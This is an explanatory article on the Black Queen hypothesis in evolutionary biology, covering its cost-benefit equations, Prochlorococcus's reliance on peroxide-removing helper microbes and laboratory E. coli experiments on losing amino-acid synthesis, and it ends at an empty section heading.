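# The Black Queen hypothesis and dependence on AI: losing abilities that a partner supplies

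## What the Black Queen hypothesis claims

The Black Queen hypothesis is a theory in evolutionary biology about how organisms come to depend on their neighbours. It concerns abilities that take resources to maintain and also benefit nearby organisms. If enough neighbours have such an ability, an individual that loses it saves those resources and still receives the benefit, so natural selection can favour the loss. That individual's descendants may then be unable to live without the neighbours. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) proposed the idea to explain why some of the most abundant bacteria in the ocean lack an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, a poison that sunlight produces in seawater. People who hand a task to an AI system can likewise lose the skill for it, or never learn it, and the hypothesis offers one way to think about when that reliance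 is safe.

The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to score as few points as possible. The queen of spades carries as many points as all the other cards together, so everyone tries to avoid it, but the card has to stay in play and someone ends up with it. Similarly, a Black Queen function is one that the community needs, that is a burden to perform, and that partly benefits others.

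Bacteria lose functions through mutation. For example, a loss-of-function mutation can disable the gene for an enzyme, so that the cell stops making the enzyme. An organism that still performs the function is called a helper, and one that has lost it and relies on helpers is called a beneficiary. The word "helper" doesn't imply generosity. A function is leaky if performing it also benefits neighboring cells, whether or not the helper benefits in return. A cell that destroys a poison inside itself, for instance, also draws the poison out of the surrounding water, which makes the cells next to it safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that the helpers may simply be the lineages that were slowest to lose the gene.

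The paper offers several candidates besides breaking down peroxide. Nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen gas into a form that living things can use, takes a lot of energy, and some of the fixed nitrogen escapes from the cells that make it. In the oceans, the species that fix nitrogen make up less than 1 per cent of the cyanobacteria, a large group of photosynthetic bacteria. Other microbes secrete molecules that bind scarce iron and keep it dissolved, and cells that do not make them can take up the iron too.

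### The benefit and the cost of losing a function

Morris and colleagues compare what a mutant saves with what it misses. To build a copy of itself, a cell needs a certain amount of whatever resource is scarcest in its surroundings, such as iron. This amount is its cell quota. The benefit of loss, B, is the proportion of the quota that the mutant no longer needs:

B = (QA − QM) / QA

Here QA is the quota of the ancestor, which still performs the function, and QM is the quota of the mutant. If the ancestor needs 1,000 units of iron and the mutant needs 998, B is 0.002, which is the paper's estimate for an ocean bacterium that loses the enzyme that breaks down peroxide. The paper assumes that the saving raises growth in the same proportion. For a cell that divides once a day, the ratio of mutants to ancestors would then double roughly every 500 days if the loss did no harm.

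Whether it does harm depends on how much of the function still gets done. The effective rate of the function for a given organism, k, is its own rate plus whatever leaks from its neighbours:

k = k0 + Σ (Ni · Li · ki), summed over the strains i = 1 to S

The symbol k0 is the rate at which the organism itself still performs the function, which is zero after a complete loss. S is the number of strains in the community, Ni is the density of strain i, and ki is the rate at which one cell of that strain performs the function. Li is the leakiness coefficient, the proportion of that activity that benefits others. A strain can therefore be an important source because it is numerous, its cells are very active, or it leaks a lot.

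The cost of loss, C, is the proportion of its maximum growth that the mutant forgoes at this level of supply:

C = (μM − μ) / μM = (kM − k)(μM − μ0) / (μM · kM)

In this formula μ is the mutant's present growth rate and μM is its maximum. The rate of the function that just permits maximum growth is kM, and μ0 is the growth rate when nobody performs the function at all. The right-hand side assumes that growth rises in a straight line from μ0 to μM as k rises from zero to kM. Morris and colleagues chose the straight line for simplicity and expect their general conclusions to hold for more complicated relationships. If the mutant cannot live alone, μ0 is zero and the formula reduces to

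C = (kM − k) / kM

which is just the unmet fraction of the need. This is obligate dependence: without the supply the organism cannot survive or reproduce.

A mutant spreads when B exceeds C. If B is 0.002 and the mutant has lost the function completely and cannot live alone, it spreads only when neighbours supply more than 99.8 per cent of the need. At exactly 99.8 per cent it breaks even, and at 99.7 per cent C is 0.003 and it loses ground. If the mutant can manage half its maximum growth unaided, the break-even point falls only to 99.6 per cent. For a mutant that cannot live alone but saves more, with B at 0.1, the break-even point is 90 per cent. A small saving can therefore drive the loss of a vital function, but only where the supply is very nearly complete.

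### When helpers and beneficiaries coexist

The saving B is constant, but the cost C depends on how many helpers remain. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 helpers in a millilitre of water leak exactly what a beneficiary needs, and that B is again 0.002. With 1,500 helpers, C is zero and beneficiaries get the full advantage. They multiply, and because they compete with the helpers for the same iron, helpers become rarer. At 998 helpers, C equals B and both types grow equally fast. At 990 helpers, C is 0.01, so beneficiaries grow more slowly than helpers, and the helpers recover.

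Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, which means that a type's advantage shrinks as the type becomes more common. It allows the two types to coexist even in uniform surroundings where they compete for one limiting resource. Helpers can be a small minority at this balance. In the example, they make up about 1 per cent of the cells if the water holds 100,000 cells per millilitre.

The outcome changes when unrelated species also supply the function and do not compete with the mutant or its ancestor. The supply then does not fall as the ancestor declines, so C stays below B, and Morris and colleagues expect the mutant to drive its ancestor to extinction. *Beyond the Black Queen Hypothesis* (Mas, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2016) reports both outcomes in simulations that tracked individual organisms. The mutants replaced their ancestors when another species produced enough of the shared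 product, but never displaced them entirely when the ancestors were the only helpers. When the mutants needed more of the product, they settled at lower numbers and the helpers at higher ones.

In a whole community, Morris and colleagues predict, losses continue in species after species until no further loss would pay for anyone.

All this assumes well-mixed water in which every cell has equal access to the supply. Where cells stay in place, each cell's supply depends on its neighbours. Fullmer, van Dijk and Takeuchi (2025), in *Interaction range of common goods shapes Black Queen dynamics*, examined the effect of changing the distance over which cells share a product. According to a 2026 review, *Spatial structure*, they obtained three kinds of outcome: a split into producers and non-producers, communities in which every member depended on others, and the collapse of entire ecosystems. The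 rule that loss stops in time therefore depends on some helpers being left within reach to recover. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* similarly cautions that mutants which gain from gene loss do not necessarily come to coexist stably with producers.

### Drift, unneeded traits, cheating and cooperation

Organisms also lose genes by chance. In a small population, a broken gene can spread to every member because the few individuals that left offspring happened to carry it. Biologists call this genetic drift. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual rule of thumb for when drift matters more than selection. Selection determines whether a gene is kept if the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation) multiplied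 by the difference in fitness that the gene makes is above one, and drift does if the product is below one. For a fitness difference of 0.002, the dividing line is a population of 500. Ocean bacteria are far more numerous than that, which is why Morris and colleagues attribute their gene losses to selection. Bacteria that live inside host cells have small populations, and only a few of them pass to the next host. *Metabolic Complementation in Bacterial Communities* describes how such bacteria can come to depend on one another through random gene losses that brought no advantage to either.

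Martínez-Cano and colleagues add, however, that a population of any size will lose a working gene, even if selection doesn't favor the loss, when mutation breaks the gene faster than selection removes the broken copies. The laboratory bacteria in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (Ramesh, Fara and colleagues, 2026) leaked too little for losing amino-acid production to be an advantage, but the paper describes how this other kind of loss could happen in nature. Where food already contains plenty of amino acids, a cell that can no longer make them suffers no penalty, so disabling mutations accumulate. The resulting organism looks just like a Black Queen beneficiary, so to support the hypothesis, a biologist has to show that the loss raised growth as well as that the dependence exists.

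An organism may also lose a trait because it no longer needs it. The leprosy bacterium, which lives inside human immune cells, carries more than 1,000 broken genes, and the review *Interactions in the microbiome* presents it as a case in which many genes were lost because their functions were no longer needed. Selection may favour such a loss, since it too can save resources. But Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, point out that this kind of loss creates no beneficiaries. An organism that has lost an unneeded trait does equally well without neighbours that still have the trait, whereas a beneficiary does worse or dies without them.

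Cheating resembles the Black Queen process more closely. Biologists usually reserve the word for a mutant that stops doing its share and gains at the expense of others in its species. Morris and colleagues give the example of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells gather into a structure that spreads spores. Most of the cells have to become the structure's non-dividing base and outer layer. Mutants that rarely do so leave more than their share of spores, and as they become common, the total number of spores can fall.

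A Black Queen beneficiary harms its helpers only if the same scarce resource limits both, as happens when a new mutant first spreads among its own ancestors. If different resources limit them, the helper loses nothing and may even gain. For example, the peroxide-sensitive ocean bacteria are photosynthetic, and the microbes that protect them probably live largely on the carbon compounds these bacteria produce.

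Hesse and O'Brien say that "cooperation" is the label that causes the most trouble. They define a trait as cooperative if it benefits the recipient and selection has favoured it at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants do not produce dung because it feeds beetles, so the elephant is not cooperating. The same holds for a bacterium whose waste happens to nourish another. Fullmer and colleagues give a similar warning about microbes. On the Black Queen account, microbes became dependent because they gained from losing a function, although they often grow faster together than alone in the laboratory, which looks like mutual aid.

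This matters because true cooperation is hard to explain between unrelated organisms. When helping is a net loss to the helper, selection can sustain it only among relatives. The condition is Hamilton's rule, rB > C, where r is the relatedness of the two parties, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper (B and C have different meanings in the Black Queen equations). The Black Queen hypothesis doesn't require relatedness, because no organism has to evolve to help another. The helper performs the function for its own benefit, and the beneficiary merely stops performing it.

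Cooperation and accidental benefit can overlap. Iron-binding secretions may be cooperation within a species, sustained because they benefit close relatives, and an accidental benefit to other species nearby. Dependence can also turn into cooperation later. Hesse and O'Brien describe how one strain loses one function and its partner then loses another. Each then does better by producing more than it needs, because supplying the partner increases what the partner leaks back.

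### How common such dependence is

Hesse and O'Brien describe an open dispute about how common dependence is among microbes. Attempts to grow bacteria in the laboratory may have failed for as many as 99.9 per cent of species, and some of these start to grow once microbiologists add neighbouring microbes or their secretions. Genome analyses also suggest that the vast majority of species lack key genes for essential metabolism. Both findings are consistent with most microbes depending on others. But a species may fail to grow because nobody has reproduced the chemistry of its habitat, and a gene that seems to be missing may just be unrecognised. Studies that measure dependence directly tend to find it extremely rare. Critics reply that these studies use species that already grow alone in the laboratory, which are unlikely to be beneficiaries, and give them so many nutrients that competition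 prevails.

The newest evidence suggests that dependence is widespread but does not settle the matter. For *Microbial model communities exhibit widespread metabolic interdependencies* (2025), Pacheco-Valenciana, Tausch and colleagues diluted Baltic Sea water into cultures that each started with anywhere from about two cells to a million. They recovered 72 species from 204 of the resulting communities. Four species appeared only alone, 20 appeared both alone and with other species, and 48 appeared only with other species. Those 48 had, on average, less complete genetic pathways for making amino acids and vitamins. In communities of more than three species, the members together had the steps that individual members lacked.

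That is suggestive, but the researchers did not systematically test whether the 48 could have grown alone. Also, 31 of the 72 appeared only in the communities of more than three species, perhaps partly because of which cells landed together.

They also discuss a conflicting analysis of more than 26,000 bacterial genomes, which found that auxotrophs, organisms that cannot make a nutrient they need, were common among bacteria that live on or in a host but relatively rare in water and soil. The results conflict partly because the studies classified bacteria differently. The larger analysis counted a bacterium as an auxotroph only if more than 40 per cent of the genes in a pathway were missing. Pacheco-Valenciana and colleagues used no cutoff and treated self-sufficiency as a matter of degree, reasoning that a cell may lack a few steps and need only a half-finished ingredient from outside.

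Even if researchers agreed on how common dependence is, its cause would remain uncertain. Hesse and O'Brien note that most evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing genomes after the fact. A microbe can become dependent by losing a gene or by gaining one that lets it live on another species' waste, and present-day genomes do not readily show which happened. Dependence on outside nutrients seems common in at least some habitats, but it is much less certain how much of it arose in the way Morris and colleagues describe.

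### Leaky supply, excludable supply and the outside option

*Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus*, a 2026 paper, defines a leaky function as one whose products the performer cannot keep entirely for itself. By contrast, a supply is excludable if the supplier can withhold it from a chosen recipient. Street lighting is leaky because it reaches everyone nearby, while a metered electricity connection is excludable because the company can cut off one house and still serve the rest of the street.

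Leakiness can sometimes evolve. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that destroys it can hardly avoid protecting its neighbours. But amino acids mostly leave a cell through transport proteins, as Ramesh and colleagues explain, and mutations can change such proteins. Morris and colleagues remark that where leakiness can evolve, helpers probably need some return from their beneficiaries, or strains that leak less would outcompete them. Leaking less does not make a cell an excluding supplier, because it reduces the supply to all neighbours alike, and exclusion requires some way to treat recipients differently.

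The harm from losing a supply depends on the recipient's outside option, meaning what it would have if the relationship ended now. Bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point. For a beneficiary that has only one supplier and can no longer perform any of the function itself, the outside option is μ0, the growth rate when nobody performs the function, which is zero in the worked example. The ancestor grew 0.2 per cent more slowly than a fully supplied mutant, but it could grow at that rate alone. The mutant gains very little and loses almost all of its outside option, but the comparison of B with C does not include the lost outside option, because both describe growth at the present level of supply. Selection can therefore favour losing a function even when the loss leaves the organism helpless if the supply later fails.

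Mas and colleagues write that a dependent species is in a weakened position, while helpers gain some security because the community cannot do without them. Further losses of function may widen this gap. Morris and colleagues observe that B, the saving from losing a function, is a proportion of the cell's whole quota, so a fixed saving is proportionally larger in a cell that already needs less. Dropping a function that uses 2 units of iron saves 2 per cent in a cell that needs 100 units, and 2.5 per cent in one that needs only 80.

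The outside option also depends on how many suppliers there are. A beneficiary can depend completely on a function but hardly at all on any one supplier. If ten strains each leak 15 per cent of what the beneficiary needs, any one of them can disappear and the rest still provide 135 per cent. If a single strain provides everything, the beneficiary dies if that strain disappears.

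## Prochlorococcus: an ocean bacterium that stopped breaking down peroxide

*Prochlorococcus* is a genus of photosynthetic bacteria that lives in the sunlit layer of the open ocean, mostly between 40 degrees north and 40 degrees south. It is the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. According to *Quantification of the coupled dynamics of marine microbes and reactive oxygen species*, it and its sister genus, *Synechococcus*, carry out up to about half of the carbon fixation in the sea. Unlike most other cyanobacteria, *Prochlorococcus* lacks *katG*, the gene for catalase-peroxidase, an enzyme that is probably cyanobacteria's main defence against hydrogen peroxide in the surrounding water.

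Peroxide forms near the ocean surface when sunlight, especially ultraviolet light, reacts with dissolved organic matter, and rain adds more. *Prochlorococcus* survives there because other microbes remove the peroxide.

### Survival with and without helpers

The main evidence for this dependence comes from Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth*. On a voyage from Hawaii to Australia, they found that the peroxide concentration in the surface layer was mostly 75 to 150 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). It soon fell below 10 nanomolar beneath that layer.

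These readings reflect both peroxide production and removal. To measure production alone, the researchers took surface water from 11 places in the Atlantic and Pacific, filtered out the microbes and left the water on deck in sunlight for 24 hours. Peroxide rose from about 100 nanomolar to an average of 800, although the results varied widely between places. It did not change in water kept in the dark. The average of 800 is a worst case, because it represents a cell that stays within about five metres of the surface all day with no other microbes around.

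The team then exposed laboratory cultures to peroxide at a natural density of about 100,000 *Prochlorococcus* cells per millilitre. Over 48 hours, the number of cells held steady or rose slightly at doses up to 200 nanomolar, but fell at 400 and above. At 800, more than 99 per cent of the cells disappeared. Under the electron microscope, many of the cells that remained after a peroxide dose had holes in their membranes.

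When the cultures also contained a million cells per millilitre of *Alteromonas*, a bacterium that feeds on organic matter, *Prochlorococcus* tolerated at least ten times the peroxide dose that had killed it alone. That concentration is typical of all bacteria combined in surface water, so *Alteromonas* stood in for the whole community in these experiments.

The researchers also tested whether *Alteromonas* helped in some other way, such as by releasing a nutrient. They grew it in seawater medium for 24 hours, filtered it out, and then added *Prochlorococcus* at only 100 cells per millilitre. The *Prochlorococcus* grew well. But when the researchers also restored the peroxide to its original 200 nanomolar, which such sparse cultures cannot tolerate, the improvement disappeared. Any other changes *Alteromonas* had made to the water were therefore not enough without the removal of peroxide.

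*Prochlorococcus* gets other help besides the removal of peroxide. *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus* reports that substances *Alteromonas* releases prolong the growth of *Prochlorococcus* in laboratory cultures. The protection from peroxide also does not depend on one gene. *Alteromonas* mutants without working catalase still protected *Prochlorococcus* in liquid, apparently because they had other ways to destroy peroxide.

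According to the 2012 paper that proposed the Black Queen hypothesis, sunlit sterile seawater accumulates enough peroxide "in a few hours" to kill *Prochlorococcus*. The deck measurements behind that statement compared only the starting peroxide level with the level 24 hours later. Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025), in *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, tested shorter exposures by adding pyruvate, which destroys peroxide within minutes, to end them. Twelve hours at 600 or 800 nanomolar killed about 99 per cent of the cells, while 12 hours at 400 nanomolar left 60 per cent alive. Twelve hours was the shortest exposure they tried, so the lethal time at the higher doses may be shorter. The deaths became visible only about 48 hours after the exposure began, so a cell can be fatally damaged well before it disappears from the count.

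*Prochlorococcus* does remove peroxide, but so slowly that only a dense population makes much difference. In one of the 2011 experiments, a strain at 100,000 cells per millilitre protected another strain that started at 100 cells per millilitre from peroxide. In another, a culture at the higher density, which is typical of the ocean, died when light kept producing peroxide in the water. *Prochlorococcus* can therefore live alone in some laboratory conditions, but it has almost no chance of surviving alone at the sunlit ocean surface.

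### Evidence that the ancestors had the gene

*Prochlorococcus* may never have had *katG*. Bacteria often pass the gene between species, so *Synechococcus* might have acquired it after the two genera separated.

In the 2012 paper, Morris and colleagues compared the family tree of the *katG* gene with that of the bacteria. None of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes then available contained *katG*, but most of the *Synechococcus* genomes did. All the marine *Synechococcus* versions of the gene sat together on one branch. If different strains had picked it up from different outside sources, their versions should have been scattered across the tree. Morris and colleagues concluded that the simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of the two genera had *katG* and several lineages later lost it, including all of *Prochlorococcus*. A single acquisition early in the history of *Synechococcus*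 could leave a similar pattern, so the trees make a loss likely but don't prove it.

The same paper also suggests that regaining *katG* would bring *Prochlorococcus* no net benefit. These bacteria seem to pick up foreign genes about as readily as many others do, and *katG* often moves between organisms. If having the gene were an advantage, some strain should have it by now, but none does.

Differences within *Prochlorococcus* provide more evidence. MIT9313, a strain in the 2011 experiments, belongs to the lineage that branched off earliest. It lives in deeper water with very little peroxide, yet it was the only strain that could grow at 800 nanomolar. The lineages that later moved into the peroxide-rich surface layer are more sensitive. This pattern makes sense if other microbes were already removing peroxide there, because the newcomers could then lose defences they would otherwise have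 needed. MIT9313 also lacks *katG*, so the later lineages must have lost other protection as well. That protection may have included a thicker cell wall or a protein that binds iron, which would otherwise react with peroxide to form something more destructive.

None of this establishes that selection caused the loss. The 2011 paper still allowed for genetic drift, which the 2012 paper rejects. The 2011 paper also suggested that losing catalase might have a different advantage for cells at the surface. In human skin cells, catalase produces another harmful form of oxygen under ultraviolet light, and if the bacterial enzyme does the same, losing it might help the cell directly. A decisive test would be to put a catalase gene into *Prochlorococcus* and see whether it grows better or worse in surface conditions, but the genetic tools for this did not exist in 2011.

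### How quickly the loss could spread

If selection was responsible for the loss of the gene, it acted on a tiny saving, estimated at 0.2 per cent of the cell's iron. Morris and colleagues had to calculate this figure for their 2011 paper because they had no *Prochlorococcus* with the gene to compare.

Each complete enzyme contains four iron atoms. The calculation estimates the number of enzymes per cell from *Escherichia coli*, a much-studied gut bacterium, which has about 1,270 copies of an average protein. A *Prochlorococcus* cell has about one seventeenth of the volume, so it should have about 75 copies, containing 300 iron atoms, or about 0.2 per cent of the cell's iron. The same method gives savings of 0.14 per cent for phosphorus and 0.05 per cent for nitrogen. These estimates assume that catalase was about as common as an average protein. If the ancestor made ten times as much, the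 iron saving would be nearer 2 per cent.

The 2012 paper uses the 0.2 per cent figure to estimate how long a mutant without the gene would take to replace its ancestors. It assumes that cells divide once a day, which gives a growth rate of 0.693 per day (the natural logarithm of 2). The mutant's advantage is 0.2 per cent of this, or 0.00139 per day. The paper estimates the world population at about 10^25 cells, assuming 10,000 cells per millilitre in the top 10 metres of water across a quarter of the Earth's surface.

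If the mutation starts in a single cell, the ratio of mutants to ancestors begins at 1 to 10^25. To reach 99 per cent of the population, it has to rise to 99 to 1. The ratio grows exponentially, so the time needed is

t = ln(99 × 10^25) / 0.00139 per day ≈ 62.2 / 0.00139 per day ≈ 45,000 days

which is about 123 years, in line with the paper's "fewer than 125". For roughly the first 105 of those years, the mutants would make up less than 1 per cent of the population. They would then go from 1 to 99 per cent in about 18 years.

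The result depends much more on the size of the saving than on the size of the population. Halving the saving would double the time, but a population ten times as large would add only four and a half years, because the time grows with the logarithm of the population size. Even with a saving of 0.02 per cent, the mutants would take over in about 1,200 years, which is still very fast for evolution.

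The density of 10,000 cells per millilitre is at the low end of what researchers count at sea, but the other inputs are assumptions. The calculation treats the world's *Prochlorococcus* as one evenly mixed population of constant size. It also assumes that iron limits growth, that a 0.2 per cent saving makes cells grow 0.2 per cent faster, and that the first few mutants don't die by chance. Most importantly, it assumes that other microbes remove enough peroxide for the mutant to suffer no harm. Even enough harm to cancel the advantage would probably be too small to detect in culture experiments like those above. The calculation therefore suggests that, if other microbes protected the mutants almost completely, even a very small saving could have led the entire population to lose the gene within a couple of centuries.

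### Rival phytoplankton as helpers

Early work treated the helpers as bacteria like *Alteromonas*, which may feed on what *Prochlorococcus* releases. Calfee and colleagues asked whether competitors of *Prochlorococcus* also protect it. They grew it with two strains of *Synechococcus* and with the tiny single-celled algae *Micromonas* and *Ostreococcus*. All of them photosynthesise and need many of the same scarce nutrients as *Prochlorococcus*.

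To imitate heavy rain, the researchers raised peroxide to 350 nanomolar all at once. *Prochlorococcus* alone fell to about a hundredth of its starting number. With *Synechococcus* at natural density, the fall was about ten times smaller, and with *Alteromonas*, *Prochlorococcus* was unharmed. To imitate a sunny day, they added 800 nanomolar in steps. More than 99.9 per cent of the *Prochlorococcus* died alone, and about 90 per cent died with *Synechococcus*. The small algae gave similar protection in a slightly milder version of the test. *Alteromonas* again prevented any deaths.

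The competitors removed peroxide more slowly, mainly because there were fewer of them. *Alteromonas* removed much of the peroxide within 12 hours, while *Synechococcus* removed hardly any on the first day and cleared it over the following days. By then, most of the *Prochlorococcus* had already been exposed to enough peroxide to kill them.

Calfee and colleagues estimated how much peroxide each group removes in the ocean by multiplying the removal rate per cell by the number of cells. At one cell per millilitre, *Alteromonas* removes 0.00236 nanomolar a day, *Synechococcus* 0.002 and the small algae 0.008. At 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 cells per millilitre respectively, they remove 236, 20 and 8 nanomolar a day, so *Alteromonas* and bacteria like it account for about 89 per cent of the total.

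But the figure of 100,000 is right only if every bacterium of this broad type removes peroxide as well as *Alteromonas* does, and some of the most common ones lack catalase. If the figure is 10,000, these bacteria remove about 24 nanomolar a day, and the competitors account for slightly more than half of the removal. The figures for the competitors are also uncertain, because some *Synechococcus* strains have no catalase and the most common small algae have never been grown in a laboratory. If only a tenth of the competitors remove peroxide, *Alteromonas* and similar bacteria account for most of the removal whether the figure is 100,000 or 10,000.

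So the study adds to the list of helpers but doesn't establish how many there are. It also shows that a helper need not gain anything from the beneficiary. *Synechococcus* uses iron to make catalase, which protects the competitor that outnumbers it. It can't easily stop, because it needs the enzyme to survive. *Resource competition modeling suggests hydrogen peroxide determines competitive outcomes among oligotrophic cyanobacteria* describes one way *Synechococcus* may benefit from the remaining peroxide. *Prochlorococcus* is better at taking up ammonium, a nitrogen nutrient, but a poison that harms only the stronger competitor can allow both to survive on the same nutrient.

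Having several kinds of helper partially protects *Prochlorococcus*. Based on these experiments, if *Alteromonas* and similar bacteria disappeared, the competitors would save some cells from a peroxide surge, but most would still die.

### Help at higher carbon dioxide

A helper can also provide less help while it is still alive. In *The impact of elevated CO2 on Prochlorococcus and microbial interactions*, Hennon, Morris and colleagues (2017) grew *Prochlorococcus* with *Alteromonas* at roughly today's carbon dioxide level of 400 parts per million and at 800, a projection for 2100. At the higher level, *Alteromonas* reduced the activity of its catalase gene, and the mixed cultures removed peroxide about six times more slowly. *Prochlorococcus* grew more slowly and more of it died.

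The loss of help was only part of the reason, because *Prochlorococcus* also changed its own metabolism at 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide. For instance, it built fewer of the compartments in which it fixes carbon.

Barreto Filho, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Community context and pCO2 impact the transcriptome of the “helper” bacterium Alteromonas*, investigated why *Alteromonas* cut back on catalase. The enzyme that fixes carbon in photosynthesis sometimes takes up oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, producing by-products such as glycolate, some of which leak out of the cell and feed other microbes. This happens less often when there is more carbon dioxide, so *Prochlorococcus* should release less glycolate. At 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the researchers found signs that *Alteromonas* was under less stress from peroxide and similar chemicals inside its own cells, which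 they link to the change in its food. With less stress, it would need less catalase. They call this a possible explanation, and it rests largely on patterns of gene activity.

If this is right, *Prochlorococcus* indirectly reduced its own protection by changing what it released. The change made conditions easier for *Alteromonas*, which then removed less of the peroxide in the surrounding water.

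Lu, Entwistle and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of marine phytoplankton and Alteromonas bacteria in response to pCO2*, tested whether evolution would restore the help. They kept six pairs of *Prochlorococcus* and *Alteromonas* lineages at each carbon dioxide level for about 500 generations. They expected that *Alteromonas* might adjust its gene activity and become a good helper again at 800 parts per million, but it became a worse one. More cultures of the original *Prochlorococcus* died when paired with evolved *Alteromonas* than with the original *Alteromonas*, and the evolved helpers no longer made *Prochlorococcus* grow faster than it did alone. *Alteromonas* that had spent the 500 generations with other kinds of algae slowed its growth. The decline occurred in lineages from both carbon dioxide levels, so it was not just a response to the extra carbon dioxide.

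*Prochlorococcus* became less dependent on *Alteromonas*. Its cultures still died more often without *Alteromonas* than with it, but the difference was smaller than for their ancestors. Lineages that evolved at 800 parts per million also lost the growth penalty that their ancestors had at that level. Every lineage had mutations next to a gene that helps protect cyanobacteria from this kind of damage, and most had similar mutations next to a second such gene. These mutations probably changed how active the genes were, but the researchers did not test the mutations separately.

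Lu and colleagues conclude that the relationship is not a stable mutualism, in which each side would gain by helping the other more. That conclusion is well supported for these two strains in a test tube, but it is harder to extend to the ocean. If a few mutations can make *Prochlorococcus* hardier, wild populations should have acquired them long ago. Lu and colleagues say they do not know why wild populations remain so vulnerable.

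The carbon dioxide experiments also used a single strain of helper. The ocean has many, and others may not reduce their help at the same time. Knight and Morris (2020), whom Lu and colleagues cite, found that *Synechococcus* helped *Prochlorococcus* grow in acidified water. But if higher carbon dioxide changed the diet of many helpers in the same way, they would all reduce their help together, and having many of them would offer little protection.

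### Why a passive helper cannot bargain

Barreto Filho and colleagues describe *Alteromonas* at high carbon dioxide as "effectively withholding help". This accurately describes the effect on *Prochlorococcus*, but removing peroxide is a leaky function, so *Alteromonas* cannot exclude one neighbour while protecting the others. If *Alteromonas* stopped removing peroxide while levels were high, it would endanger itself as well as *Prochlorococcus*.

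For the same reason, *Alteromonas* can't get more in return when *Prochlorococcus* becomes more dependent on it. A *Prochlorococcus* cell that has lost its last defences gets the same cleaned water as one that could survive alone. In this respect, a leaky supply is safer for the beneficiary than one the supplier can withhold, even though the beneficiary would do equally badly without either.

But *Alteromonas* has no reason to keep up the supply for *Prochlorococcus* either. It makes as much catalase as it needs itself, so it made less when its internal stress fell, even though *Prochlorococcus* still needed as much protection. A supplier that benefited from helping would have had a reason to continue. *Prochlorococcus* gave nothing in return that it could increase, and it had no agreement to enforce. In the 500-generation experiment, the partial recovery of its own defences reduced its risk.

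## Laboratory E. coli: how fast dependence evolves and who becomes dependent

*Prochlorococcus* lost its catalase gene so long ago that biologists can only infer the cause, but they can watch losses happen in laboratory bacteria. *Escherichia coli* can go through ten generations in a day, and researchers can freeze samples along the way, revive them later and grow the descendants in competition with their ancestor.

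*Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function* describes one such experiment with the same enzyme. The researchers gave a peroxide-sensitive strain of *E. coli* the gene *katG* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. When a cell divides, one daughter sometimes fails to inherit the plasmid. In medium without peroxide, cells that had lost the plasmid outcompeted the carriers, because making the enzyme used resources. In medium with peroxide, carriers and non-carriers coexisted for at least 1,200 generations, as the hypothesis predicts for helpers and beneficiaries. But the researchers had added this function themselves, in a form that cells lose easily. The amino acid experiments tested whether *E. coli* would also lose abilities of its own.

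### Losing the ability to make amino acids

*E. coli* can make all 20 of the amino acids from which cells build proteins. Researchers first tested the value of this ability by deleting some of the genes behind it. The resulting mutants, called auxotrophs, can outgrow normal cells when their surroundings contain enough of the nutrient they can no longer make. *Less is more* (2014) argued that such advantages can explain why so many bacteria have lost biosynthetic genes, the genes for making nutrients. But because researchers deleted the genes deliberately, these experiments do not show how often such losses would arise and spread on their own.

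D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, let the losses arise by themselves. They kept eight populations in a simple medium with all 20 amino acids added, and eight in the same medium without them. Every day they moved about 1,000 cells from each population into fresh medium, where the cells multiplied to about a million. That takes ten doublings, so 2,000 generations took roughly 200 days. At intervals the researchers grew 1,000 colonies from each population and checked which failed to grow without added amino acids.

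The populations with added amino acids gave these results:

| Generation | Populations with detectable auxotrophs | Share of auxotrophs in those populations |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 500 | 0 of 8 | – |
| 1,000 | 4 of 8 | 0.8 to 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 2 of 8 | 5.7 to 20% |
| 2,000 | 6 of 8 | 0.6 to 7.5% |

Auxotrophs arose quickly and in most populations, but they remained a minority and their numbers fluctuated. In one population they made up 5.7 per cent at generation 1,500 and had fallen below the detection limit by generation 2,000.

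By generation 2,000, the auxotrophs that persisted needed ten different amino acids on average, and some needed all 20. Several of these needs could have arisen from a single mutation, because a mutation in a gene that regulates others can shut down several pathways at once.

The speed of the rise gives a rough estimate of the auxotrophs' advantage. In the population that reached 20 per cent, they rose from no more than about 1 cell in 1,000 at generation 500 to 1 in 5 at generation 1,500. If selection alone caused this, the ratio of auxotrophs to other cells grew by at least 0.5 per cent per generation on average. The corresponding figure for *Prochlorococcus* losing *katG*, based on the estimated amount of iron saved, is about 0.14 per cent.

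But other useful mutations in the same cells may have caused some of that rise. Direct competition tests have the same weakness. With amino acids in the medium, 28 evolved auxotrophs outgrew the ancestor, but without amino acids they did worse than it. Self-sufficient strains from the same populations outgrew the ancestor in both conditions, so 2,000 generations had evidently produced improvements unrelated to losing the ability to make amino acids.

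D'Souza and Kost therefore took 13 mutations that they had found only in auxotrophs and put each into the ancestor on its own. They count seven as causing auxotrophy. Four of the seven made the ancestor grow faster when amino acids were available, and the others had no statistically clear effect. This is the study's best evidence that losing the ability was an advantage in itself, at least for some of the mutations.

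The source of the advantage is less clear. It may come from saved resources, as the Black Queen account assumes, but D'Souza and Kost also suggest that the mutations may redirect the cell's metabolism usefully, or that auxotrophs may use the added amino acids as food. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Living on the neighbours

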